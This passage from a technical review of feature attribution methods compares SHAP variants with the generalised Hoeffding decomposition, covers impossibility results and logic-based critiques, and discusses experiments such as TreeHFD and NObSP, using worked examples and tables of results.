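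For some distributions, no method can both disregard a model's outputs where there are no data and give zero attribution to every feature the model ignores. In Kumar and colleagues' example, the third feature always equals $x_1x_2$, so the models $x_3$ and $x_1x_2$ have the same outputs on all data. The first model ignores features 1 and 2, and the second ignores feature 3. A method that uses only these outputs must give both models the same attributions, so it would have to give all three features zero, and the attributions couldn't add up to a varying output. The generalised decomposition can do both only because the assumptions above exclude such features.

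Features that nearly determine one another cause a milder problem. In the earlier stability example, the features are almost identical, so the model $10(x_1 - x_2)$ hardly varies on the data. But the model is additive, so its components are $10x_1$ and $-10x_2$ when the features have mean zero, just as under interventional SHAP. The generalised decomposition therefore lacks the stability that Miroshnikov and colleagues proved for conditional SHAP.

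### The product of two correlated features

For additive models, the generalised decomposition and interventional SHAP give the same attributions. The attributions differ when a model has interactions, and the example $f(x) = x_1x_2$, with standard normal features of correlation $\rho$, is simple enough to work out by hand.

The mean output is $\rho$. Given $x_1$, feature 2 has mean $\rho x_1$, so the expected output is $\rho x_1^2$ and the conditional main effect is $\rho(x_1^2 - 1)$. This suggests trying $f_1(x_1) = a(x_1^2 - 1)$ and $f_2(x_2) = a(x_2^2 - 1)$ with an unknown number $a$. Given $x_1$, the mean of $X_2^2$ is $\rho^2x_1^2 + 1 - \rho^2$, so the average of $f_2$ is $a\rho^2(x_1^2 - 1)$. The equation for the main effect becomes

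$$a(x_1^2 - 1) = \rho(x_1^2 - 1) - a\rho^2(x_1^2 - 1),$$

which gives $a = \rho/(1 + \rho^2)$, in agreement with a table of Bénard's. The alternating procedure reaches this value step by step. It starts from the conditional coefficient $\rho$, continues with $\rho - \rho^3$ and $\rho - \rho^3 + \rho^5$, and converges to $\rho/(1+\rho^2)$.

The interaction is whatever remains of $f$ after subtracting the constant and the main effects. Adding half of it to the main effect of feature 1 gives the attribution

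$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[x_1x_2 - \rho + c\,(x_1^2 - x_2^2)\bigr], \qquad c = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}.$$

Interventional SHAP gives the same formula with $c = 0$, and conditional SHAP gives it with $c = \rho$. For $\phi_2$, the last term changes sign. The table shows the results at the input $(2, 1)$ for $\rho = 0.8$, where the output is 2 and the mean output is 0.8.

| | Interventional | Generalised Hoeffding | Conditional |
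|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of feature 1 | −0.80 | 1.46 | 2.40 |
| Main effect of feature 2 | −0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 2.80 | −0.26 | −1.20 |
| Attribution to feature 1 | 0.60 | 1.33 | 1.80 |
| Attribution to feature 2 | 0.60 | −0.13 | −0.60 |

Interventional SHAP treats the two features alike because the model only multiplies them. Conditional SHAP gives feature 2 a negative attribution because $x_1 = 2$ leads us to expect an output of 3.2, and learning that $x_2 = 1$ lowers this to 2. The generalised decomposition lies between them. If the correlation is weak, it nearly agrees with conditional SHAP, since $\rho/(1+\rho^2)$ is then close to $\rho$. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the model becomes almost $x_1^2$ on the data, and each feature's main effect tends to half of the variable part. Each conditional main effect instead tends to the whole variable part, so the interaction must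 cancel one of them.

(Chastaing and colleagues print $x_1x_2$ minus its mean as the interaction in their example $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$. That can't be right for correlated features, because the expected value of $x_1x_2$ given $x_1$ varies with $x_1$. The product contributes main effects there too.)

### Whether a main effect created by the data describes the model

The main effect of feature 1 is a U-shaped curve, even though the model's output is a straight line in $x_1$ for any fixed $x_2$. The U-shape comes entirely from the correlation. If the same model were applied to a population with $\rho = -0.8$, the curve would be an inverted U.

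The U-shaped curve summarizes the model's outputs on the data very well, and it shows a great deal about which outputs go with which values of $x_1$ in this population. With two features, the constant and the main effects form the additive function closest to $f$ in mean square. For $\rho = 0.8$, they account for 95 per cent of the output variance, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 5. The interventional main effects both equal the constant $-\rho$, so they account for none of the variance and do not show how the outputs vary with $x_1$.

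But the curve is misleading as a description of the function itself, because its height depends on how often the two features agree in sign in the population. The generalised decomposition never credits a feature that the model ignores, but it can still present a joint effect of two used features as separate effects of each. It is therefore more faithful than conditional SHAP in how it treats ignored features, but less faithful than interventional SHAP in describing what happens when we set one input and leave the other alone. Bénard considers it an advantage that the decomposition moves as much as possible into main effects, because curves are easier to read than interactions. This is an advantage only for readers who know that the curve depends on both the model and the data.

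### An explicit solution for categorical features

For a long time the main obstacle was practical. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes computing the decomposition as a difficult and open problem, with closed formulas only for independent inputs. Ferrere and colleagues removed part of the obstacle in 2026 for categorical features. For each set $S$ and each choice $z$ of categories other than the last one, they define

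$$\phi_S^{(z)}(x) = \frac{\prod_{i \in S}\bigl(\mathbf{1}[x_i = z_i] - \mathbf{1}[x_i = \text{last category}]\bigr)}{p_S(x_S)},$$

where $p_S(x_S)$ is the probability of the observed values in $S$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For a yes-or-no feature that is 1 with probability $q$, the function equals $1/(1-q)$ at 0 and $-1/q$ at 1, so its mean is zero.

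Dividing by $p_S$ makes the functions $\phi_S^{(z)}$ hierarchically orthogonal. When we average $\phi_S^{(z)}$ times a function of only some of the features in $S$, the probability in the average cancels the denominator, leaving the numerator, which sums to zero over any feature in $S$ that the other function doesn't use. Every model is a weighted sum of the functions $\phi_S^{(z)}$, and a system of linear equations determines the weights. Grouping the terms by $S$ gives the components.

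The decomposition is unique if every combination of categories can occur. Otherwise, there are more functions than the data can distinguish. For example, if two yes-or-no features are always equal, a model can be written in terms of either one. In such cases, Ferrere and colleagues go through the functions from small sets of features to large and keep only those that add something new. In one test, feature 3 always equalled feature 2, and the model was the sign of $x_1 - x_2 + \tfrac12x_3$. The procedure assigned everything to features 1 and 2 and nothing to feature 3, even though the formula uses feature 3. Feature 3 would have received feature 2's credit if it had come before feature 2 in the list.

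The method works quickly when a model is close to additive on the data. On a data set of 8,124 mushrooms with 22 features, main effects alone reproduced a classifier's output almost perfectly in 0.3 seconds. Main effects fail when the output depends on combinations of features. They explained only 0.3 per cent of the output variance for a network that classifies poker hands, as expected, since single cards matter little in poker. For a network that recognises handwritten digits in black-and-white images, main effects explained 54 per cent, and 10,000 functions, which took 15 minutes to fit, explained 86 per cent.

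### A basis for continuous features

The same group then extended the construction to continuous features. Ferrere and colleagues assume that the features lie in the box $[-1, 1]^d$ and that their joint density stays between two positive constants there. In place of the differences of indicators they use Legendre polynomials, a standard family $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \dots$ of polynomials of degree 1, 2 and so on that are orthogonal and integrate to zero over $[-1, 1]$. For each set $S$ and each choice of degrees $m_j \ge 1$ for its features, the new function is

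$$\xi_S^{(m)}(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2^{\,d-|S|}}}\cdot\frac{\prod_{j \in S}\varphi_{m_j}(x_j)}{p_S(x_S)}.$$

Hierarchical orthogonality follows as before, because the density cancels and leaves a polynomial that integrates to zero. For example, if two features have the joint density $\tfrac14(1 + \rho x_1x_2)$, the simplest pure interaction is proportional to $x_1x_2/(1 + \rho x_1x_2)$, which reduces to the plain product only when $\rho = 0$.

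Ferrere and colleagues prove that these functions form a Riesz basis. Every function with finite variance is a unique, possibly infinite, weighted sum of them, and the sum of the squared weights lies between fixed positive multiples of the function's mean square. The basis functions needn't be orthogonal. The proof starts from ordinary products of Legendre polynomials, which are orthogonal, and divides those belonging to each set $S$ by $p_S$. If the densities stay away from zero and infinity, this step is invertible and changes a function's mean square by at most a fixed factor in either direction. The component $f_S$ is the sum of the terms belonging to $S$.

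To estimate the components, they take these steps:

- Standardise each feature and apply the hyperbolic tangent, which maps it into the box. Since the distribution moves with the scale, this leaves the exact components unchanged.
- Estimate the densities of single features and pairs from the data, and raise any estimate below a small threshold, usually 0.01, to that threshold.
- Keep only the functions for single features or pairs, with degrees up to at most 10.
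- Fit their weights by least squares to the model's outputs on the data rows, after a selection step that discards unhelpful functions.

The procedure needs no access to the model's internals and never evaluates the model on a mixed input. For each of six public data sets, Ferrere and colleagues applied the procedure to a neural network with three hidden layers. They also ranked the features by the average size of their estimated main effects and compared this ranking with Kernel SHAP's.

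| Data set | Rows | Features | Components included | Output variance explained | Rank correlation with Kernel SHAP | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 17,379 | 8 | Up to pairs | 91% | 0.86 | 5.7 |
| California housing | 20,640 | 8 | Main effects | 88% | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| Census income | 48,842 | 14 | Main effects | 94% | 0.97 | 0.6 |
| Electrical grid | 10,000 | 12 | Up to pairs | 95% | 0.89 | 1.4 |
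| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | Up to pairs | 99% | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| Superconductivity | 21,263 | 81 | Main effects | 89% | Not compared | 3.5 |

The explained variance measures how well simple functions can imitate the network on the rows used to fit them, which makes it weaker evidence than it may appear. For the diabetes data, the procedure had 741 candidate functions and only 768 rows, so a close fit was likely even if the selection step discarded many of the functions.

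The rankings by main effects and by Kernel SHAP mostly agree. One exception is the day of the week in the bicycle data, which accounts for 2 per cent of total importance by main effects and 10 per cent by Kernel SHAP. Hiabu and colleagues found that the working-day feature in such data acts mainly through its interaction with the hour, which counts towards the Kernel SHAP ranking but not towards the main effect.

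Ferrere and colleagues argue that an explanation shouldn't aim to reproduce the last few per cent of the output, and they regard the scatter in SHAP plots as noise. This is doubtful for a trained network. Its output at a given input is fixed, so the missing part is also part of what the network computes. With independent features, the scatter in exact SHAP values comes from interactions.

The components themselves were tested on a function of three features with a known decomposition. The estimated main effects followed the true ones closely, and feature 3, which the function ignores, got almost nothing. But Kernel SHAP and four other methods passed the same test. The pairwise correlations were only about 0.17, which is too weak to separate the methods well.

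### Data that violate the density assumption

The density must be positive everywhere in the box, so any combination of feature values within their ranges must be possible. Real data often violate this assumption. No adult is two metres tall and weighs 30 kilograms, even though each value may occur separately. A feature computed from others, such as body mass index alongside height and weight, confines the data to a surface inside the box, so the features have no joint density. Images violate the assumption even more severely, because nearly all combinations of pixel values look like random noise and never occur.

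Unbounded features violate the theorem's assumptions more subtly. The hyperbolic tangent maps a normal feature into the box, but the resulting density falls to zero at the edges. The theorem then no longer applies, although the problem concerns only extreme values, which are rare in the data. When Ferrere and colleagues tested three such features, with correlations of 0.5 before the transformation, the estimated main effects still followed the true ones. Large empty regions in the middle of the box are more serious, because the formula divides by densities that are close to zero. Raising those densities to a threshold keeps the numbers finite but loses hierarchical orthogonality. Ferrere and colleagues have not yet analysed how fast the estimates improve with more data, or how errors in the densities affect them.

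### TreeHFD and its link to TreeSHAP

Bénard's algorithm, TreeHFD, works with ensembles of decision trees, so it doesn't need to estimate a smooth density. Each tree splits the features at a limited number of values. These values define a grid, and TreeHFD fits components that are constant within each cell. Hierarchical orthogonality becomes a finite list of conditions on cell averages, which the algorithm adds to a least-squares fit of the tree's outputs. Summing the results over all trees gives the components of the ensemble. The version of the decomposition that Bénard defines on these grids is unique even when the features are unbounded.

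Bénard tested the algorithm on $\sin(2\pi x_1) + x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ with six normal features that had pairwise correlations of 0.5. The function's exact components are known because its two products have the same form as the one in the worked example. TreeHFD's total squared error fell from 1.94 to 0.14 as the sample grew from 100 to 10,000 rows.

In the same experiment, Bénard compared the main effects and interactions from TreeSHAP, the standard fast method for computing SHAP values of tree models, with the exact components under each of the three definitions. The table gives the mean squared errors for 5,000 rows.

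| Component | Error against generalised Hoeffding | Error against interventional | Error against conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of feature 1 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Main effect of feature 2 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Main effect of feature 3 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Interaction of features 1 and 2 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Interaction of features 3 and 4 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

TreeSHAP came closest to the generalised Hoeffding decomposition except on the main effect of feature 2, although it wasn't designed to compute that decomposition. It doesn't seem to converge to it, however, since its total error stayed between 1.2 and 1.3 from 1,000 rows onwards. Bénard has no theoretical explanation for the link yet.

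On nine public data sets, the TreeHFD components left at most 3 per cent of the output variance unexplained. The correlation between an interaction and its own main effects never exceeded 0.07, while under TreeSHAP it reached 0.9. In the California housing data, the interaction of longitude and latitude accounted for 16 per cent of the output variance under TreeSHAP but only 4 per cent under TreeHFD. TreeHFD assigned the difference to the main effects, and its longitude curve showed a clear peak at the San Francisco Bay Area that was largely absent under TreeSHAP. TreeHFD needs the trees' splits, so applying it to a neural network requires first training a tree ensemble to imitate the network.

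## Whether attributions predict how a model behaves nearby

A large attribution doesn't necessarily mean that changing the feature would change the output, and an attribution near zero doesn't necessarily mean that it wouldn't, although many people read attributions this way. A linear model shows the problem. Let $f(x) = 10x_1$, with $x_1$ uniform between −1 and 1. The mean output is zero, so the SHAP value of feature 1 is $10x_1$. At $x_1 = 0$ the attribution is 0, but raising $x_1$ by 0.1 raises the output by 1. At $x_1 = -0.5$ the attribution is −5, but raising $x_1$ still raises the output. The attribution correctly gives the difference between the output and its mean, but the slope is 10 everywhere.

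People make this mistake in practice. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) cites a study of the eligibility rules for cancer trials. The study concluded from Shapley values near zero that some rules had no effect on the survival results. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such conclusions have no general guarantee for neural networks.

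### The impossibility theorem

The theorem concerns attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, which is the efficiency axiom. It is linear if, in a model without interactions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own term were the whole model. Shapley's linearity axiom is different because it concerns sums of games. For an additive model, the two properties imply the interventional SHAP formula, $\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$, where $f_j$ is the term for feature $j$. Interventional SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients for sufficiently smooth models. With a single baseline, each expectation is the value at the baseline.

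The formula depends on the value of $f_j$ at the input and on its average, but not on its slope at the input. We can therefore leave a model unchanged near the input and change it farther away to give the attribution any value we like. For example, if $f(x) = 10x_1$ up to $x_1 = 0.2$ and has slope $\beta$ beyond that point, the attribution at $x_1 = 0$ is $1.6 - 0.16\beta$. This is 0 when $\beta = 10$ and 8 when $\beta = -40$. A model that follows $-10x_1$ up to 0.2 and then has slope −60 also gets 8, even though it falls around zero, where the first model rises.

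Bilodeau and colleagues express the general result as a hypothesis test. A user considers two ways in which the output might respond as feature $j$ moves within a distance $\delta$ of its current value, such as rising and falling, and has to decide between them from the attributions. Specificity is the probability of recognising the first behaviour, for whichever model makes this hardest. Sensitivity is the same for the second behaviour. For every complete and linear method and every decision rule,

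$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin achieves 1/2 for each, and always giving the same answer achieves 1 for one and 0 for the other. In this sense, the user can't be sure of doing better than random guessing.

The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around its current value, with some of the reference distribution (or the baseline) outside the neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave as specified nearby and are piecewise linear further away. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not.

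### What the theorem does not cover

Specificity and sensitivity are worst cases over a class of models, so the theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't establish how often attributions mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate an average for a very simple family of models, $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, where $a$ is standard normal. If the mean of $X^n$ lies between 1/2 and 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for more than a quarter of the models. The proof also requires $X$ to have mean zero, which the statement omits. For example, if $a = 1$, $n = 2$ and the feature has variance 0.75, the slope is 1 and the attribution is −0.75.

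The theorem covers conditional SHAP only when the features are independent. When they are dependent, conditional SHAP's attribution to $x_1$ in $x_1 + x_2$ varies with $x_2$, so the method isn't linear in the sense the theorem requires. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for this case but leave the proof to future work.

The theorem also covers only attributions at a single input. For $10x_1$, the attributions 0 at $x_1 = 0$ and 1 at $x_1 = 0.1$ together give the slope. In general, the change in the sum of the attributions equals the change in the output, by efficiency. But anyone who can compute SHAP values at a second input can also evaluate the model there, which takes much less computation.

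A differentiable model's gradient describes its response to small enough changes, but can mislead over larger ones. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail even in arbitrarily small neighbourhoods. How small a change must be for the gradient to describe it depends on the model, so Bilodeau and colleagues' result for gradients, which uses one neighbourhood for all models, is too strong. For example, $Kx^2$ and the zero function both have gradient 0 at the origin, but for large $K$ they differ considerably even a short distance away.

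### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether ordinary training avoids the worst cases. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. At 20 test inputs per data set, they moved one feature at a time up or down by as much as 10 per cent of its range. They tried to predict from the attribution whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

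SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Three local methods, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

The poor result is partly due to how they turned attributions into predictions. For the question about direction, they predicted an increase whenever the attribution exceeded a threshold, whatever the feature's value. With a threshold of zero, this rule is wrong for half of all inputs even for $10x_1$. Dividing the attribution by the feature's distance from its mean would recover the slope of a linear model, except at the mean. This may also be why Integrated Gradients generally did better with every feature's minimum as the baseline than with its mean. With the minimum, no feature is below its baseline, so the attribution has the same sign as the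 average slope along the path.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model at enough nearby inputs to answer it. For example, they ask whether a 5 per cent change in ten pixels can change the output of a model of limited steepness by more than 1 per cent. With about 20,000 evaluations, this method detects such sensitivity more than 90 per cent of the time and gives no false positives. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, but a few are often enough for one feature.

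### Whether components do better

The value of a Hoeffding component at a single input is no better a guide to how the model behaves nearby. The models in the proof are additive, so their main effects equal their SHAP values, and no rule based on the main effects at that input can do better than one based on the SHAP values. For $10x_1$, the main effect at $x_1 = 0$ is also 0, although the slope is 10.

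Plotting the component as a curve helps because it shows the slope. The main effect of $10x_1$ is a straight line with slope 10, and the curve for the bent version changes slope at 0.2. But a main effect is an average over the other features, and with strong interactions it may not describe any particular input. The table shows an example with $f(x) = x_1 + 3x_1x_2$, where both features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and $x_1$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while $x_2$ stays at −1.

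| | At $(0.5, -1)$ | At $(0.6, -1)$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of feature 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Interaction | −1.5 | −1.8 | −0.3 |
| Output | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.2 |

The output falls even though the main-effect curve rises. To predict the change correctly, we have to add up the changes in every component that involves feature 1, with the other features held at their values for this input. With many features there may be too many components to add up, and the sum only gives the change we could get by evaluating the model twice.

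The main effects can account for nearly all the variance and still give the wrong slope. In $x_1 + 0.05\,x_2\sin(100x_1)$, with the same distribution, the main effect of feature 1 is $x_1$, which accounts for 99.9 per cent of the output variance. Its slope is 1, but the model's slope in $x_1$ at $(0, -1)$ is −4. The interaction is small but varies quickly with $x_1$, so it matters to how the output responds to small changes in $x_1$ and hardly at all to how it responds to large ones.

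Dependence between features adds another difficulty. In the earlier example, $x_1x_2$ with correlation 0.8, the generalised Hoeffding main effect of $x_1$ has a slope of about 1.95 at $x_1 = 2$. The model's slope in $x_1$ there is $x_2$, which may be negative.

### The logic-based critique

Some researchers in formal logic criticise SHAP using a stricter definition of when a feature matters. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their current values keeps the output the same, or within a chosen tolerance, whatever values the others take, however far from their current ones. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

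Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, construct a continuous model of two features between 0 and 2. Its output is $x_1$ plus a multiple of $x_1 - 1$ that depends on both features. Whenever $x_1 = 1$ the output is 1, so at $(1, 1)$ feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant. With independent, uniform features and a positive constant $\alpha$ that sets the size of the effect, the values are:

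| Known features | Expected output | Component | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $1 - \alpha$ | $1 - \alpha$ | No |
| 1 | 1 | $\alpha$ | Yes |
| 2 | $1 + \alpha$ | $2\alpha$ | No |
| 1, 2 | 1 | $-2\alpha$ | Yes |

Feature 1 gets $\alpha - \alpha = 0$ and feature 2 gets $2\alpha - \alpha = \alpha$, which can be as large as we like. Interventional and conditional SHAP give the same values here because the features are independent. The same thing can happen in infinitely differentiable models.

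The components only partly solve this problem. They show that feature 1 has an effect, but they also give the irrelevant feature 2 a main effect of $2\alpha$. The full effect of a feature, which is the sum of all components involving it, is zero for feature 2. An irrelevant feature's full effect can never exceed the tolerance, because changing that feature alone can't change the output by more than that.

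Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, reports how common the conflict is among all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. For 62 per cent of them, an irrelevant feature has a larger absolute SHAP value than a relevant one at some input. For 12 per cent, a relevant feature has a SHAP value of zero at some input. The conflict is therefore not limited to rare functions, but these percentages include functions where it occurs at only one of the 16 inputs, and trained networks are not a random sample of functions.

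### A different value function

Marques-Silva blames the value function, not Shapley's theory, and proposes one that sets $v(S) = 1$ if $S$ is sufficient and $v(S) = 0$ otherwise. At $(1, 1)$ in the example above, feature 1 gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0. In general, a feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) describes a similar choice in database research, where the value function can be a query's yes-or-no answer instead of an average.

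These scores add up to 1 and are never negative, so they don't indicate the size or direction of an effect. With continuous inputs, they can also depend heavily on the tolerance. An example is $10x_1 + x_2$ at the origin, with both features between −1 and 1. If the tolerance is 0.1, only the two features together are sufficient, so each gets 1/2 even though one slope is ten times the other. If the tolerance is 2, feature 1 alone is sufficient, so the scores are 1 and 0.

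Checking sufficiency over all possible inputs is hard for a large network, so the group's software, nuSHAP, checks it on a sample. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) compared nuSHAP's rankings of the top five features with SHAP's on eleven data sets. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, average agreement ranged from 0.84 for decision trees on the iris data to 0.00 for a network that classifies handwritten digits. They conclude that the two sets of rankings are essentially uncorrelated, which overstates the disagreement for the decision trees. The comparison also can't show which ranking is better, because it uses the critics' own scores as the standard.

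One defence of SHAP is that it answers a different question. In the example, the output is $\alpha$ above its mean, and learning that $x_2 = 1$ before learning any other feature raises the expected output by $2\alpha$. Crediting feature 2 is reasonable if we want to explain why the output differs from its mean, but not if we want to know what keeps the output at 1. This defence is better than the one some users give, which is that SHAP is widely used and has contributed to discoveries, and to which Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity doesn't establish rigour.

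In *Shapley-Based Structural Analysis of Neural Calibration for Stochastic Volatility Models*, Afzali, Della Corte and Papapantoleon (2026) studied networks that infer the parameters of financial models from option prices. They treated SHAP and nuSHAP as complementary, using SHAP to measure sensitivity and nuSHAP to measure sufficiency. For one of the financial models, the nuSHAP scores helped them remove many of the network's inputs while matching the original accuracy.

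### Shapley residuals

In the critics' example, feature 1 gets zero because it adds $\alpha$ when it arrives first and $-\alpha$ when it arrives second. Shapley residuals, which Kumar and others proposed in 2021, can help a reader spot such cancellation. Michiels and colleagues describe them as measuring how far a feature's marginal contributions are from those in the nearest game where every feature contributes a fixed amount, whichever coalition it joins.

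Residuals distinguish the earlier models $x_1 + x_2$ and $2x_1x_2$, which get the same attributions at $(1, 1)$. Feature 1 always contributes 1 to the first model, so its residual is zero, but it contributes 0 to the second model if it comes first and 2 if it comes second. Residuals reflect interactions in the model under interventional SHAP, but under conditional SHAP they can also come from dependence between features. For example, the earlier model $f(x) = x_1$ has no interactions, but when its two features are always equal, feature 1 contributes 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second.

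An attribution with a residual of zero may still fail to predict how the model behaves nearby. The model $10x_1$ has no interactions, so its residual is zero at every input.

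## Experiments on neural networks

Nobody can work out the main effects and interactions of a trained network by hand, as we can for $x_1 + x_2x_3$. Experiments on networks therefore need another standard of correctness, and the choice of standard largely determines which method scores best. Most experiments so far use tabular data or small networks, so they are weak evidence about large networks.

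### Reading main effects from the last hidden layer

*NObSP* (Nonlinear Oblique Subspace Projections; Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) extracts one function per feature from a trained network. The method relies on the linear last layer that nearly all networks have. If $z(x)$ is the vector of activations just before that layer, the output is $w^\top z(x) + b$, so all of the network's nonlinearity is in $z$.

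For each feature $k$, they run the $N$ rows of a data set through the network twice. In one run they keep feature $k$ and set all the others to zero, which is the mean of a standardised feature. In the other they set only feature $k$ to zero. They subtract the mean of each activation and collect the results in two matrices with $N$ rows, $Z_k$ and $Z_{(k)}$. Linear combinations of the columns of $Z_k$ are functions of feature $k$ alone, and those of $Z_{(k)}$ are functions of the other features. The contribution of feature $k$ is

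$$g_k = Z_k\bigl(Z_k^\top Q_{(k)} Z_k\bigr)^{\dagger} Z_k^\top Q_{(k)}\,\tilde y.$$

Here $\tilde y$ contains the network's outputs on the data rows minus their mean, $Q_{(k)}$ subtracts from a vector its least-squares fit on the columns of $Z_{(k)}$, and $\dagger$ denotes a pseudoinverse. The method fits $\tilde y$ by least squares on both sets of activations together and keeps the part that belongs to feature $k$. The matrix that maps $\tilde y$ to $g_k$ is an oblique projector. The interaction residual is $\tilde y - \sum_k g_k$, the part of $\tilde y$ that the contributions don't explain.

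An ordinary orthogonal projection would ignore the other features and count shared information twice. For $x_1 + x_2$ with correlation 0.8, it gives feature 1 the function $1.8x_1$, which is also the conditional main effect, while the oblique projector gives $x_1$.

The method passes two of the earlier tests. If the network's output does not depend on feature $k$, setting that feature to zero leaves the output unchanged, so the columns of $Z_{(k)}$ reproduce $\tilde y$ exactly, and both $Q_{(k)}\tilde y$ and $g_k$ are zero. If feature $k$ only adds a term $h(x_k)$ to the rest of the model, then $\tilde y$ is the sum of a function in the column span of $Z_k$ and one in the column span of $Z_{(k)}$. As long as the two spans share no nonzero function, the method returns $h(x_k)$ minus its mean. Neither result requires independent features.

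But the result can depend on how a network computes its output, so two networks with the same output at every input can get different decompositions. Take $x_1x_2$ with standard normal features of correlation 0.8. One network might have the hidden units $(x_1+x_2)^2$ and $(x_1-x_2)^2$ and output a quarter of their difference. With feature 2 at zero, both units equal $x_1^2$, and the method finds the main effect $0.49(x_1^2-1)$, as in the generalised Hoeffding decomposition. Another network might compute the product earlier and have $x_1x_2$ as its last hidden unit. With feature 2 at zero, this unit is always zero, so the method finds no main effect and treats everything as interaction. Caicedo and colleagues prove that their decomposition is unique, but only for a given network, data set and baseline.

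They also say that the method, unlike a partial dependence plot, avoids extrapolating to unlikely combinations of features, which is only partly true. (A partial dependence plot shows the average output for each value of a feature, which is the interventional main effect plus a constant.) The outputs in $\tilde y$ come from real data rows, but the functions available to the least-squares fit come from inputs with one or more features at zero. These inputs can be as unrealistic as the ones that interventional SHAP uses. In their census data, each category has its own column, so an input with all columns but one at zero describes someone with no occupation or no marital status. The network's behaviour at such inputs can distort the shape of $g_k$.

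### Why different tests favour different methods

To test whether the method recovers known functions, Caicedo and colleagues generated 1,000 data points from $|x_1| + x_2^3 + e^{x_3} + \sin(2x_4)$. They added a little noise and a fifth feature that has no effect. They trained networks on 80 per cent of the points with three random seeds, then compared each feature's attributions with its true term on the remaining points, after centring both. The recovery score is the share of the term's variance that the attributions reproduce, so a score of 1 is perfect. The last row of the table comes from a separate test on nine real data sets.

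| | NObSP | KernelSHAP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery of the true terms | 0.989 | 0.966 | 0.922 |
| Average absolute attribution to the unused feature | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Share of the network's output that the attributions reproduce | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Faithfulness correlation, lowest to highest | 0.764 to 1.000 | 0.756 to 1.000 | 0.954 to 1.000 |

NObSP recovers the true terms best, but this comparison uses the formula behind the data as its standard, while an explanation of a network should match the network. If the networks had learned an exactly additive function, all three methods would have returned the same curves up to a constant, because each of them gives an additive feature its own term. The differences must therefore come mainly from small interactions that the networks learned by mistake. KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients include shares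 of these interactions in their attributions. NObSP moves them to the residual, which improves its score but is also why its contributions reproduce only 97.5 per cent of the output.

The same caution applies to the unused feature, because a network trained on noisy data may respond to it slightly, and a small attribution could then be correct. A comparison with partial dependence would also have been useful, since it separates main effects from interactions without a projector. A comparison with SHAP values can't show whether the projector itself helps.

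Faithfulness correlation is a more common test. It sets one feature at a time to its baseline, records how much the output changes, and checks whether features with larger attributions cause larger changes. Caicedo and colleagues used it to compare Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and NObSP on nine tabular data sets with 4 to 124 input columns, ranking the features by average absolute attribution. Integrated Gradients scored highest on eight data sets, and all three methods scored 1 on the ninth, the iris data. NObSP scored higher than KernelSHAP on four of those eight and lower on the other four.

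This test measures a feature's full effect, including interactions. An example is $x_1 + 6x_2x_3$, with a baseline of zero and independent features uniform between −1 and 1. Resetting feature 1 changes the output by 0.5 on average, and resetting feature 2 or 3 changes it by 1.5. Integrated Gradients and baseline Shapley give average absolute attributions of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75, so they also rank features 2 and 3 first. A method that reports only main effects ranks feature 1 first, because the main effects of features 2 and 3 are zero. Integrated Gradients had a further advantage in these experiments because it used the same baseline as the test, while KernelSHAP averaged over 50 data rows.

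Caicedo and colleagues acknowledge that no measure of this kind is neutral. They also tried one that uses only real inputs. It takes pairs of test rows that differ mainly in one feature and correlates the difference in output with the difference in that feature's attribution. NObSP did best on two data sets and KernelSHAP on six, and on the census data KernelSHAP tied with Integrated Gradients. The correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.86, so even between two similar inputs, the change in an attribution often predicted the change in the output poorly. We should expect KernelSHAP to lead, because a SHAP value includes at least a share of the interactions that help determine such a change.

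In the image experiments, the method explains the network's output in terms of its last channels instead of the pixels. The output is a linear function of those channels, so these experiments don't test how the method separates interactions. Over 24 combinations of network and data set, the method's heat maps picked out important regions almost as well as those from Grad-CAM, the standard gradient-based method, with an average score of 0.594 compared with 0.606 for Grad-CAM.

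### Additive models that produce SHAP values

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, train a model that is a sum of components with at most $k$ features each, in such a way that the components yield conditional SHAP values. The training minimises

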